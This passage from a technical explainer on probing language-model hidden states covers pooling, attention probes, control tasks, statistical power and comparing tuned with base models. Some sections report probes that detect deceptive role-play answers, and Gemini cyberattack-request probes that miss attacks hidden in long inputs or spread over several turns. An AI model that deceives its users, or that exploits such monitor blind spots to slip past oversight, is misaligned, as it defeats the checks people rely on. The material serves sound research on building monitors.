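Averaging did better than the best single token, even though the researchers chose that token by comparing every position with the image model. Averaging over the prompt gave only 0.184, so the generated text made the caption's content easier to recover. Wang and colleagues also compared hidden states with reference solutions to maths and science questions and with the structures of 1,024 proteins. In both cases, a mixture of the beginning, middle and end of the generated text did better than any one of the three. But they trained no probes in these experiments, and a high CKA doesn't guarantee that a particular property, such as a missing refund, is easy to read.

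The benefit of averaging also depended on which model wrote the text. When Qwen3-14B processed text from the weaker OLMo3-7B, its CKA rose at first as the average included more tokens, then fell. Wang and colleagues suspect that errors in the text caused the fall, such as OLMo3 placing a Dublin power station in Canada. In a crossed comparison, where each model reads both models' replies, averaging over the whole reply may therefore work better for one model's replies than for the other's.

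Using the last token sometimes works better than averaging over tokens. In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026), the last token gave a mean AUROC of 0.952 over 20 domains, compared with 0.932 for the average of the response tokens and 0.853 for the average of all tokens. The last token may do well when its hidden state contains the information needed to judge the whole text.

Training and testing should use the same rule for choosing tokens. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) found probe directions from the last token alone, then applied them to every token and kept the highest score. In every case, this did worse than scoring only the last token.

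### When pooling reverses a result

An experiment on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct shows how strongly a result can depend on pooling. The researcher trained two probes on 287 role-playing responses to distinguish honest from deceptive ones. One probe averaged over the whole response, and the other over its last four tokens. The researcher then scored 912 answers to multiple-choice questions, some of them deliberately wrong, before and after replacing each response with a fixed sentence that gave only the selected answer.

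| Pooling | AUROC, original responses | AUROC, fixed sentence | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole response | 0.221 | 0.428 | +0.207 |
| Last four tokens | 0.577 | 0.385 | −0.192 |

The fixed sentence seems to help the probe with one rule and hurt it with the other. Three of the four scores are below chance, so neither probe worked well.

The researcher acknowledges a confound in attributing the changes to the format of the responses, because the fixed sentence also removed the reasoning that the labels were based on. The answer also always came near the end of the new sentence, which may have affected the last four tokens in particular.

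The same thing could happen when comparing two contact-center models. If the tuned model writes numbered lists and the untuned one writes paragraphs, the pooling rule could determine which one appears to have more informative hidden states.

### When only a few tokens matter

Suppose an agent promises a refund in a call of 500 tokens, and only five of those tokens reveal it. A linear probe gives each of the five a score of 1 and every other token a score of 0. Averaging the scores gives the same result as scoring the average hidden state, because

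$$w^\top\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_j h_j\Big) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_j w^\top h_j.$$

Either way the result is 5/500, or 0.01, a hundredth of the original signal.

An attention probe learns which tokens to weight more heavily. The research group EleutherAI uses this version, with $K$ sets of weights called heads:

$$f = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{j=1}^{n} a_{kj}\,v_k^\top h_j, \qquad a_{kj} = \frac{\exp(q_k^\top h_j + p_k\,j)}{\sum_{i=1}^{n}\exp(q_k^\top h_i + p_k\,i)}.$$

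The vector $v_k$ scores a token in the same way as a linear probe. The vector $q_k$ determines the token's weight, and the number $p_k$ lets that weight depend on position. If $q_k$ and $p_k$ are zero, all tokens count equally and the head is an ordinary averaging probe. If $p_k$ is very large, only the last token counts.

In the refund example, suppose that one head has $p = 0$ and that $q^\top h_j$ is 6 for the five revealing tokens and 0 for the others. Since $e^6$ is about 403, the five tokens receive

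$$\frac{5 \times 403}{5 \times 403 + 495} \approx 0.80$$

of the total weight, and the output is 0.80 instead of 0.01.

The practical gain is smaller than it appears from these numbers, because averaging reduces noise as well as signal. If each token's score has independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, the average over 500 tokens has a standard deviation of 0.045, so the signal is 0.22 standard deviations. With the attention weights, the signal is about 2.2 standard deviations, a tenfold improvement. This assumes that training finds a good $q$, which takes enough examples.

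EleutherAI tested these probes on two small Gemma models and two collections of datasets, MOSAIC and Neurons in a Haystack. Averaging over tokens generally beat using the last token on MOSAIC, while the reverse was generally true on Neurons in a Haystack. On MOSAIC, attention probes with eight heads mostly beat averaging probes, but those with one head had mixed results. On Neurons in a Haystack, eight-head probes were not clearly better than last-token probes, even though an attention probe can imitate a last-token probe exactly. EleutherAI concludes that attention probes are mostly comparable to whichever of the two simpler methods suits the dataset.

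The training method also affected the comparison. Eight-head probes always beat averaging probes trained with the optimizer AdamW. They usually, but not always, beat averaging probes trained with LBFGS, which suited the simpler probes better. A badly trained linear probe can make a more complex probe look better than it is.

A small neural network is another option, and the results depend on whether it is applied before or after pooling. Max-pooling takes the largest value at each position, so the hidden states $(3,0)$ and $(0,3)$ become $(3,3)$, a combination that neither token had. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) tested both orders for detecting false statements in generated text. Max-pooling did worse than averaging in 9 of 12 settings on raw hidden states, but better in all 12 when a network transformed each token's hidden state first.

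Stacey and colleagues found that the type of classifier affected performance on new data less than the layer and tokens did. The exception was linear probes, which could be substantially less robust, depending on how they were trained. More flexible classifiers can also learn more by themselves, so controls are more important when using them.

### Long inputs and several turns

The most detailed test of these designs on long inputs is *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind. The team trained probes on a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Nearly all of the 3,175 training examples were short. The test data included prompts of up to about a million tokens, with a request hidden among code, and conversations that became malicious over several turns.

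The table gives error rates in percent for five designs. "Missed" means the probe failed to flag an attack, and "false alarm" means it flagged a harmless input.

| Probe | Long, missed | Long, false alarm | Multi-turn, missed | Multi-turn, false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average | 99.1 | 0.5 | 63.3 | 8.2 |
| Attention | 87.9 | 0.0 | 35.9 | 3.3 |
| Linear, highest running average | 1.7 | 13.6 | 5.4 | 75.4 |
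| Attention in short windows | 3.0 | 1.2 | 26.3 | 11.5 |
| Attention, trained on long inputs | 1.3 | 1.2 | 29.3 | 4.9 |

The first two probes missed only 13.7% and 10.0% of short attacks, so a test on short prompts would not have revealed the problem. The averaging probe failed on long inputs because, as in the refund example, the other tokens diluted the few revealing ones. Attention delays this dilution but doesn't prevent it. If the refund call had 900,000 tokens and still only five revealing ones, their share of the attention would fall from 80% to about 0.2%.

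Using the highest score avoids dilution, but the longer a text is, the more likely it is that some harmless passage will score highly. The third probe therefore caught nearly all the long attacks but flagged 13.6% of the harmless long prompts. The fourth, which the team selected for further experiments, computes an attention-weighted average within every window of ten tokens and takes the highest result. Averaging smooths out isolated high scores, and the short window keeps the rest of the text from diluting a real signal. Training an ordinary attention probe on long inputs also worked, but made training 22 times as expensive.

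Multi-turn conversations remained difficult. The windowed probe missed about a quarter of the attacks, and the running-average probe missed few only because it flagged almost everything. One likely reason is that the training data included only 41 multi-turn attacks. The multi-turn false-alarm rates are also imprecise, since they are all consistent with a test set of 61 harmless conversations, where 3.3% is two conversations and 4.9% is three.

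These error rates use a fixed cut-off, which the team set using validation data without long inputs. If long texts lower every score, a probe can miss nearly all attacks and still rank them above harmless prompts, so its AUROC might look much better.

A plain attention probe was enough when the training and test data were alike. On 12 public datasets with the base model Gemma 2 9B, it had a median AUROC of 0.975, compared with 0.944 for a logistic regression from earlier work. Kramár and colleagues' own linear probe reached 0.814, which they attribute to training settings tuned for larger probes. The gap between the two linear classifiers is about four times the gap between the logistic regression and the attention probe.

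### A default setup

A good starting point for comparing two decoder-only models on finished replies is a logistic regression on the hidden state averaged over the reply tokens, excluding the prompt. The researcher trains a probe on each candidate layer of both models, uses validation calls to pick one layer per model, and reports test scores for that layer and the model's last layer. The pooling rule, candidate layers and search over training settings must be the same for both models. If the probe must predict a reply that the model hasn't started, the hidden state of the last prompt token replaces the average.

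A probe for a property of a single word, such as whether the speech recognizer got it wrong, should use the hidden state at that word. If the evidence is likely to be in a few tokens, as with a promised refund, an attention probe with several heads is worth training alongside the linear one. For calls much longer than the training examples, the probe can be run on short windows or trained on longer examples. For properties that develop over several turns, the training data need many conversations where this happens.

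In an encoder-decoder model, the default applies to the decoder's hidden states.

When the two models format their replies differently, the researcher should run the probe on both the average of the token activations and the last token's activation. If which model scores higher depends on which of these is used, the difference in scores may come from the format. Rewriting both sets of replies in one format, without removing any content, would help test that.

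## Controls and sample sizes needed to read a null result

If probes score the same on two models even when the text, layer and tokens are well chosen, the models may make the property equally easy to recover. The probes may also have learned the property mostly from their own training, or the test set may have been too small to reveal a gap.

### What the probe learns by itself

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can learn without help from any structure in the hidden states. Their real task was to identify each word's part of speech, with 45 possible tags, from the hidden states of ELMo, an older recurrent language model. For the control task, they drew one random tag for each word in the vocabulary and used it wherever the word occurred. "Refund" might always count as an adverb. A probe can succeed at this only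 by recognising the word and memorizing its tag. The difference between the two scores is the probe's selectivity:

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy}_{\text{real}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{control}}.$$

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

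The larger network scores 0.1 points higher than the linear probe on the real task but memorizes far more. A probe this flexible could give two models the same score simply because it can memorize words equally well from both.

Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse the result. With a linear probe, ELMo's first layer had slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2 against 96.6) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity may be easier to recover from the first layer. A base model and its tuned version could differ in the same way, so both need the control task.

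Most of the contact-center tasks concern whole turns, which rarely repeat. If each turn had its own random label, a probe could learn nothing that applies to new turns, so the control labels have to depend on something that recurs, such as the first word or the position in the call. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used positions. Its probes predicted whether patching in a hidden state from a model's written reasoning would succeed, and patching succeeded more often with states from early positions. One control gave all states at a position the same random label. Another shuffled the real labels among the states at each position, so that only position could help predict them. The probes beat this second control by an average AUROC of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, so they were using information beyond position.

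Barez and colleagues still recommend selectivity as a check on probe accuracy. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object that it favours probes that are bad at memorizing, even though memorizing words is part of knowing a language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that trains a prompt instead of a separate classifier. The method reached 74.48% accuracy on random tags, although another comparison in the paper had suggested that it learned little by itself. The language model may therefore help with random labels too, in which case control accuracy doesn't measure only what the probe learns. Low selectivity is a good warning that a probe is too flexible, but selectivity doesn't exactly correct for that flexibility.

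### Equal accuracy from unequal effort

Two probes can end up equally accurate even if one needed far more training data. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) therefore measures the effort needed to reach an accuracy as well as the accuracy itself. In its setup, Alice has the hidden states and their labels, Bob has only the hidden states, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. If a probe gives the correct label a probability of $p$, sending that label takes $-\log_2 p$ bits, which is 1 bit when $p$ is 0.5 and about 0.15 bits when $p$ is 0.9.

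Bob needs the same probe to decode the message. In the online version of the method, Alice sends a first block of labels without a probe. Both of them train a probe on that block, and Alice uses it to encode the next one. They then retrain on everything sent so far, and continue until Bob has all the labels. The total length is

$$L = t_1\log_2 K \;-\; \sum_{i=1}^{S-1}\log_2 p_{\theta_i}\big(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\mid x_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\big),$$

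where $K$ is the number of classes, $t_i$ is the number of labels sent by the end of block $i$, and $\theta_i$ is the probe trained on those labels.

Here is an invented example with 2,000 yes/no labels:

| Block | Untuned model, bits per label | Tuned model, bits per label |
|---|---|---|
| First 125 labels | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Next 125 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Next 250 | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| Next 500 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
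| Last 1,000 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| **Total bits** | 1,569 | 1,465 |

The two probes are equally good by the last block, so comparing only fully trained probes would show no difference. The tuned model's total is still shorter because its probe needed fewer examples.

Voita and Titov applied this to ELMo with real and random part-of-speech tags. Lengths are in thousands of bits:

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Length, real tags | Length, random tags |
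|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

At layer 0, the probe is more accurate on random tags than on real ones, but the random tags take many more bits to encode. Layers 1 and 2 differ by only 0.2 points in accuracy on real tags, but the code for layer 2 is 20% longer. A team that already has a probe can compute the online code length by retraining the probe on growing subsets of the data, using the same subsets for both models.

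### Information and ease of extraction

Pimentel and colleagues also raise a more basic objection to probing. A model computes its hidden states from the text, so they cannot contain more information about a label than the text does. If different texts always produce different hidden states, they cannot contain less either. Write $S$ for the text, $T$ for the label, $h(S)$ for the hidden states, and $I$ for mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Since processing can never add information,

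$$I(T;S)\;\ge\; I\big(T;h(S)\big)\;\ge\; I\big(T;h^{-1}(h(S))\big) = I(T;S).$$

The first and last terms are the same, so all of them are equal.

In 2020 it was an assumption that different texts give different hidden states. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved it for decoder-only transformers, with probability one, in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*. For any two different prompts, the squared distance between their last-token hidden states is a very smooth (real-analytic) function of the model's weights. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set so thin that random initial weights have zero probability of landing in it. Some weights separate the two prompts, so the function isn't zero everywhere. The paper also shows that gradient descent doesn't move the weights into the thin set.

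They then compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts and found no two with the same last-token state. They also recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, without an error, from the hidden states of GPT-2 Small at every position of one layer. Nobody yet has an efficient way to do this from the last token's state alone. The result depends on the input being text. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) explains that different inputs can produce the same output when the inputs are arbitrary vectors.

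For the Llama models in the contact-center study, this means that the last hidden state contained all the transcript's information about the speaker or a pause, both before and after tuning. We need no experiment to establish that tuning left this information unchanged, and a low probe score cannot show that it is missing. The theorem does not cover hidden states averaged over tokens, such as those from Flan-T5's encoder.

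What can differ between models is how easy the information is to extract. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the example of an encrypted message. It contains the sender's plans in full, but they are of no use to someone who cannot decrypt it. Xu and colleagues therefore define usable information relative to a stated family of predictors $\mathcal V$:

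$$I_{\mathcal V}(X\to Y) = H_{\mathcal V}(Y) - H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X).$$

The first term is the lowest average loss a predictor in the family can achieve without $X$, and the second is the lowest with $X$. For a balanced yes/no label, the loss without the hidden state is 1 bit. If the best linear probe lowers the loss to 0.70 bits, the hidden state has 0.30 bits of information that linear probes can use. Computation can increase usable information, as decryption does, so tuning can increase it too. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) makes the related point that a strongly nonlinear encoding can have high total information but low usable information.

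A null result from linear probes shows only that linear probes found nothing, so the choice of probe family needs a reason. *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2022) proposes giving the probe the same form as the part of the model that receives the hidden states. For the last layer of a decoder-only model, this is a linear probe, because the output layer is linear. For attention heads, the paper uses a probe with the form of an attention head, trained to reconstruct the grammatical structure of sentences. This probe extracted up to 28.0 of an estimated 31.2 bits per English sentence from BERT, but BERT's own attention weights did not strongly resemble these structures. Such a probe therefore shows what a component could extract, and finding out what the model uses requires tests that change the hidden states.

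Flan-T5's decoder attends to each encoder token separately, so an attention probe would have suited the encoder in the contact-center study better than a linear probe on the tokens' average representation.

### Properties that tuning had no reason to change

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, showed that probes can find properties a model did not need for its task. They trained small sentence encoders to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentence pairs in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. A probe still identified the tense of new sentences with 82.8% accuracy in one recurrent encoder, compared with 82.9% when the same design was trained on mixed tenses. These figures fell to 63.1% and 63.8%, where chance is 50%, when the encoders started from random word embeddings instead of pretrained ones, which shows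 that much of the information about tense had come from the pretrained embeddings.

Ravichander and colleagues also built an artificial task in which the model had to judge whether two strings began with the same letter. They inserted the letter "c" into half of the strings at random, so it had no connection with the answer. Probes still detected the "c" well above chance, and did better in larger networks. They did not test transformers.

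A probe may already identify the speaker easily from a base model's hidden states, so it would probably score the same on the tuned model even if tuning had greatly changed the hidden states in other ways. Before running the probe, a researcher should be able to explain why better answers would require the probed property to become easier to extract.

### What the text alone gives away

A text-only baseline is a classifier that predicts the same labels without using the model, like the word-sequence classifier of Kumar and colleagues.

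*Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) shows how strong such a baseline can be. Braun trained probes to separate texts a model had probably seen from texts it had not, in order to detect whether a benchmark had been in the model's training data. On WikiMIA, a popular collection for this task, a classifier that never used the model was right about 86% of the time. The seen texts were older than the unseen ones, so they differed in topic and vocabulary. On samples from the training and validation parts of the Pile, a large text collection, the same kind of classifier scored at chance, between 49% and 52%.

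Braun's baseline combines averaged token embeddings, short character sequences, simple features such as length and punctuation, and the probabilities that another language model assigns to the text. Further controls repeat the analysis with random labels, random directions in the hidden states, texts matched for length, and two random halves of the unseen texts, which differ only by chance.

Subtracting the baseline from the probe's score can mislead. In simulations without any contamination, a test based on this difference gave a false positive between 3% and 99% of the time, depending on how many features the baseline had. Baselines are also uncertain estimates. Braun's final procedure uses a second baseline, estimated by splitting the unseen texts. One result from it looked significant at $p = 0.0075$, but $p$ rose to 0.0745 once Braun accounted for the variation between possible splits.

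When two models process the same fixed text, they share the same text-only baseline, so it cancels out when their scores are subtracted. The baseline still shows how large a gap was possible. When each model processes its own replies, each set of replies needs its own baseline, and the uncertainty in both baselines adds to the uncertainty in the gap.

### How small a gap the test can detect

Macro F1 has no simple formula for its sampling error, so the following calculation uses accuracy as a stand-in. Suppose both probes are right about 75% of the time. Each answer is right or wrong, with a variance of $p(1-p) = 0.1875$. If each model has its own $n$ test items, the standard error of the gap is

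$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{n}},$$

or 1.94 percentage points with 1,000 items per model.

A two-sided test at the 5% level counts a gap as significant if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true gap were exactly that large, the measured gap would fall short half the time. For an 80% chance of a significant result (80% power), the true gap has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger. The smallest detectable gap is therefore

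$$\delta = (1.96 + 0.84)\,\text{SE} = 2.80\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{n}},$$

which is 5.4 points for 1,000 items. Solving for $n$ gives

$$n = \frac{2.80^2 \times 2p(1-p)}{\delta^2}.$$

Detecting a gap of 0.35 points, like the fall from 75.50 to 75.15 in Flan-T5 11B's average, takes 240,000 items per model.

Testing both models on the same items is much more efficient, because items that both probes get right or both get wrong don't affect the gap. If exactly one probe is right on a share $d$ of the items, the variance of the difference per item is $d - \delta^2$, which is nearly $d$ for small gaps. Then

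$$\delta \approx 2.80\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}.$$

| | Separate items for each model | Same items, 10% disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Detectable gap, 1,000 items | 5.4 points | 2.8 points |
| Detectable gap, 2,000 items | 3.8 points | 2.0 points |
| Detectable gap, 18,000 items | 1.3 points | 0.7 points |
| Items needed to detect 0.35 points | 240,000 | 64,000 |

If the contact-center study used 2,000 test items per task, as in 2021, its nine-task averages cover 18,000 items. If the nine test sets are also independent, Llama 7B's fall of 2.18 points would be too large to attribute to the choice of test items, while a change of 0.35 points would be far too small to detect.

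Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, recommend McNemar's test for paired results like these. If $n_{10}$ is the number of items that only the first probe gets right and $n_{01}$ the number that only the second gets right,

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(n_{10}-n_{01})^2}{n_{10}+n_{01}}.$$

A chi-squared value above 3.84, with one degree of freedom, is significant at the 5% level. A 60 to 40 split of 100 items gives 4.0, which is just significant, while a 55 to 45 split gives only 1.0.

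Card and colleagues found that many language experiments are too small for the effects they study. On MRPC, a test of whether two sentences are paraphrases, the 1,725 test items could reliably detect only gains of about 1.62 points or more over the best model of the time. Papers that reported a new best result on MRPC improved on their baselines by an average of 0.63 points. Small tests also exaggerate the effects they find. If the true gap is 0.35 points and the standard error is 1 point, an observed gap must be at least 1.96 points to be significant, more than five times the true gap.

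In *On the data requirements of probing*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) estimated the statistical power of comparisons between probes. Probes for the tense of a sentence scored roughly 3 points higher on BERT's hidden states than on averaged GloVe embeddings, an older type of word vector. A test with 1,024 items was too small to detect this difference reliably, but 4,096 items were enough. The gap between BERT and a copy damaged by training on scrambled text was much larger, and 256 items were enough to detect it.

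These calculations include only the uncertainty from the choice of test items. Turns from the same call resemble each other, so a bootstrap should resample whole calls. Training the probes adds more uncertainty. In Braun's simulations without contamination, resampling the test items while keeping the fitted probe gave false alarms up to 9% of the time, compared with about 2% for a method that refitted the probe. If test items and training each contribute a standard error of 1 point, the total is 1.41 points, and the detectable gap rises from 2.8 to 4.0 points. More test items reduce only the test-item error. To measure the training error, the researcher has to retrain both probes on different samples of the training data.

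### Showing that a gap is too small to matter

Zhu and colleagues also compared a linear probe with a small neural network for detecting swapped words. The gap was about 1 point, which was not statistically significant with 16,384 test items. They treat such a result as showing no difference. A failed significance test cannot support that conclusion, because a small real gap would often fail the test too.

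An equivalence test assumes a meaningful difference exists unless the data rule it out. Before seeing the results, the researcher sets a margin, the largest gap that would be too small to matter. The researcher then runs two one-sided tests, each at the 5% level, to see whether the data rule out gaps beyond the margin in either direction. This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval, the measured gap plus or minus 1.645 standard errors, lies entirely inside the margin.

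Suppose the measured gap is −0.35 points and the margin is 2 points either way. Whether the result supports equivalence depends on the size of the test:

| Test items | Standard error | 90% interval | Significant difference? | Equivalent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 separate items per model | 1.94 | −3.5 to 2.8 | No | No |
| 4,000 shared items | 0.50 | −1.2 to 0.5 | No | Yes |
| 100,000 shared items | 0.10 | −0.5 to −0.2 | Yes | Yes |

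The first test is inconclusive, while the last finds a real difference and shows it is smaller than the margin. If the true gap is zero, a test needs about 2,100 items given to both models, or 8,000 different items for each model, to have an 80% chance of establishing equivalence within 2 points. Halving the margin requires four times as many items.

The equivalence margin should be based on the effects that the researcher would not want to miss. Training RoBERTa on transcribed speech raised its probe scores by 2.4 to 8.8 points, so showing equivalence within a margin of 2 points would rule out changes of that size. With a margin of 10 points, almost any two models would count as equivalent.

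Planting a known difference is a further check, because a procedure that misses it cannot support a null result. Zhu and colleagues added random noise to GloVe embeddings and tested whether probes could distinguish the noisy version from the original. They needed 1,024 test items when the noise variance was 0.1 and up to 16,384 when it was 0.03. Braun recommends reporting any null result together with the smallest effect the procedure can detect.

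### A checklist for null results

1. **Relevance:** Would better answers require this property to become easier to extract? If not, equal scores were likely from the start.
2. **Room for a gap:** Compare the probe's score with a text-only baseline and with a model trained directly on the task. If the two are only a few points apart, the task can hardly separate good models.
3. **Memorization:** Run a control task on both models. If the probe does nearly as well on random labels, use a simpler one.
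4. **Scope:** State the type of probe, the layer and the tokens. The null result applies only to these.
5. **Effort:** Compare description lengths or learning curves as well as final scores.
6. **Separate tasks:** Look at each task as well as the average. With nine independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 37%, so correct for the number of tests.
7. **Uncertainty:** Test both models on the same items, resample whole calls, and retrain the probes several times.
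8. **Detectable gap:** Calculate it before the experiment and confirm it with a planted difference. If it is larger than the gap that would matter, the result is inconclusive.
9. **Equivalence:** Accept "no meaningful difference" only if the 90% interval lies inside a margin set in advance.

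## Comparing the two models' states directly and testing their use

Even a null result that passes every check on that list covers only one property. When one model is a tuned version of the other, a researcher can also feed both the same text and compare their hidden states directly, without choosing a property in advance. This can reveal differences that the probes would miss, but it can't show whether those differences affect the replies. To test that, the researcher has to change the states and see how the output changes.

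### Subtracting one model's states from the other's

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran models on 10,000 passages of ordinary web text before and after tuning. They took the hidden states from the middle layer at each of the first five tokens, and averaged the difference at each position $j$ over the $N$ passages:

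$$\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(h^{\text{tuned}}_{ij} - h^{\text{untuned}}_{ij}\big).$$

The passages were unrelated to the tuning data, so a large average means that tuning adds much the same vector to the states whatever the text is about.

One way to interpret this vector is to turn it into tokens. The researchers gave the model a prompt with a pattern of repeated words, such as "man → man", replaced the state at the last token with the scaled difference, and recorded which tokens the model predicted next. For a model tuned on risky financial advice, the top predictions included "stocks", "options" and "investments". Another way is to add the scaled difference to the states at every token while the model writes. The same model then recommended high-growth stocks when asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist.

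The study covered 33 narrowly tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty were trained on documents that asserted a false fact, six on harmful advice, six on a game with a secret word, and one on number sequences that gave it a preference for cats. To measure how much the differences reveal, Minder and colleagues asked GPT-5 to work out what each model had been trained on. Another language model graded each description from 1 to 5. A description had to give roughly the right objective to earn a 2 and include specific details to earn a 4.

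| What GPT-5 received | Prompts it could send to both models | Grade 2 or higher | Grade 4 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results from the differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Results from the differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Ordinary replies only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The traces probably come from overfitting. If every training document is about baking, the model can lower its loss by representing baking all the time. Adding one web passage for every ten tuning documents weakened the traces substantially. With equal amounts of both, GPT-5's average grade never exceeded 2. In Llama 3.2 1B, the web text also weakened the false belief that the tuning was meant to teach.

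An appendix on ordinary chat tuning is more relevant to most comparisons. Minder and colleagues subtracted the states of three base models from those of their chat versions, and the results were mostly no clearer than the baselines. The exception was one token position in Qwen3 1.7B, where the difference produced seven Chinese phrases such as "under the condition", which may have little to do with chat. The researchers lacked the models' real tuning data, so they used another chat dataset. Results for three vision-language models tuned on food, medical and satellite images fell in between. The traces were faint, but GPT-5 still identified the subject better from the differences alone than from 50 prompts without them.

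Observe.AI's tuning set is probably closest to those three. Its tasks vary, but every item concerns a customer call, so a faint trace of customers and agents might show up even on unrelated text. Finding no trace would not be evidence that the states were alike, because chat tuning left almost no trace here even though it changes replies a great deal.

Averaging can hide a real difference between the two models' states. Suppose tuning adds $(1,0)$ to the state at every question and $(-1,0)$ to the state at every statement. With equal numbers of both, the average difference is zero even though every state has changed. A researcher should therefore also average the lengths of the differences, and calculate the average difference separately for different kinds of text.

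A probe can miss exactly what the average difference detects. If tuning adds the same vector $\delta$ to every state, then

$$w^\top(h+\delta) + b = w^\top h + (b + w^\top\delta),$$

so a new probe only needs a different constant $b$ to score as well as the old one. Narrow tuning on customer calls could leave an obvious trace in the states and no change at all in the nine probe scores.

### Comparing the geometry with CKA

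CKA compares how a set of inputs is arranged in the two models' states. Let $X$ and $Y$ be matrices with one row per input, containing the two models' states at some layer, with each column shifted so that it averages zero. Then

$$\text{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries.

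CKA stays at 1 if tuning rotates all the states together, scales them all by the same number or adds the same vector to each. The states of the earlier two-token models A and B differ only by a rotation, so their CKA is exactly 1, even though the models favour different tokens on every input. Adding the constant vectors that Minder and colleagues found would also leave CKA unchanged.

CKA is also insensitive to properties that occupy a small part of the state. In the earlier persona example, the topic's number was ten times as large as the persona's. If tuning set the persona's number to zero everywhere, no probe could identify the persona, but CKA would fall only from 1 to 0.99995. Usama and Chang (2026) show in *The System Prompt Illusion* that, in general, small changes lower CKA only in proportion to their square.

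For each of 17 instruction-tuned models, Usama and Chang used CKA to compare the hidden states with and without a system prompt. They tried 20 system prompts, such as instructions to play a character or reply in a certain format, on 100 user queries. They counted a layer as restructured if its average CKA with the no-prompt run was below 0.95. Averaged over the prompts, the share of restructured layers ranged from 3.6% to 68.8% across the models.

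In 14 of the models they also trained linear probes to identify which of five categories a system prompt belonged to. The probes averaged 97.8% accuracy and scored at least 85% at every layer (chance was 21%). The category was therefore readable even at layers where the geometry didn't change. Across all 17 models, those with a larger share of restructured layers tended to give replies that varied more from prompt to prompt (rank correlation 0.76). The probe scores were so close to the maximum that they could hardly rank the models in this way.

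This contrast is weaker evidence than it looks. Usama and Chang trained the probes on the difference between the states with and without the prompt, which removes much of the variation between queries. They do not mention testing on prompts absent from training, so the probes may have learned to recognise individual prompts. A probe would also find the category easily if each prompt only added its own constant vector to the states, even though CKA would stay at 1. The correlation is across models of different families and sizes, so it doesn't show that tuning one model more heavily would lower its CKA and change its replies by a matching amount.

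### Transferring a probe from the base model to the tuned one

The usual comparison trains a separate probe for each model, which hides any change in the direction that represents a property. To detect such a change, a researcher can train a probe on the base model's states and apply it, without retraining, to the tuned model's states from the same layer and text. A probe trained on the tuned model's states gives the highest score the base model's probe can be expected to reach.

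Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, did this with probes for harmful requests. The training prompts were grouped so that safe and unsafe ones shared the same alarming words, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" and the same question about a person. Tsatsos also measured the angle between the two models' directions from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one. The table gives AUROC for four base models and their instruction-tuned versions.

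| Base model | Base probe, base model | Base probe, tuned model | Tuned model's own probe | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.872 | 0.899 | 33.6° |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.925 | 0.948 | 24.2° |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.926 | 0.951 | 17.4° |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.938 | 0.948 | 17.1° |

The old probe did about as well on the tuned models as on the base models, although the directions had clearly rotated. The result was similar for reasoning models trained from the same base models on another model's solutions, where the directions rotated by 30° to 35° and AUROC changed by at most 0.011.

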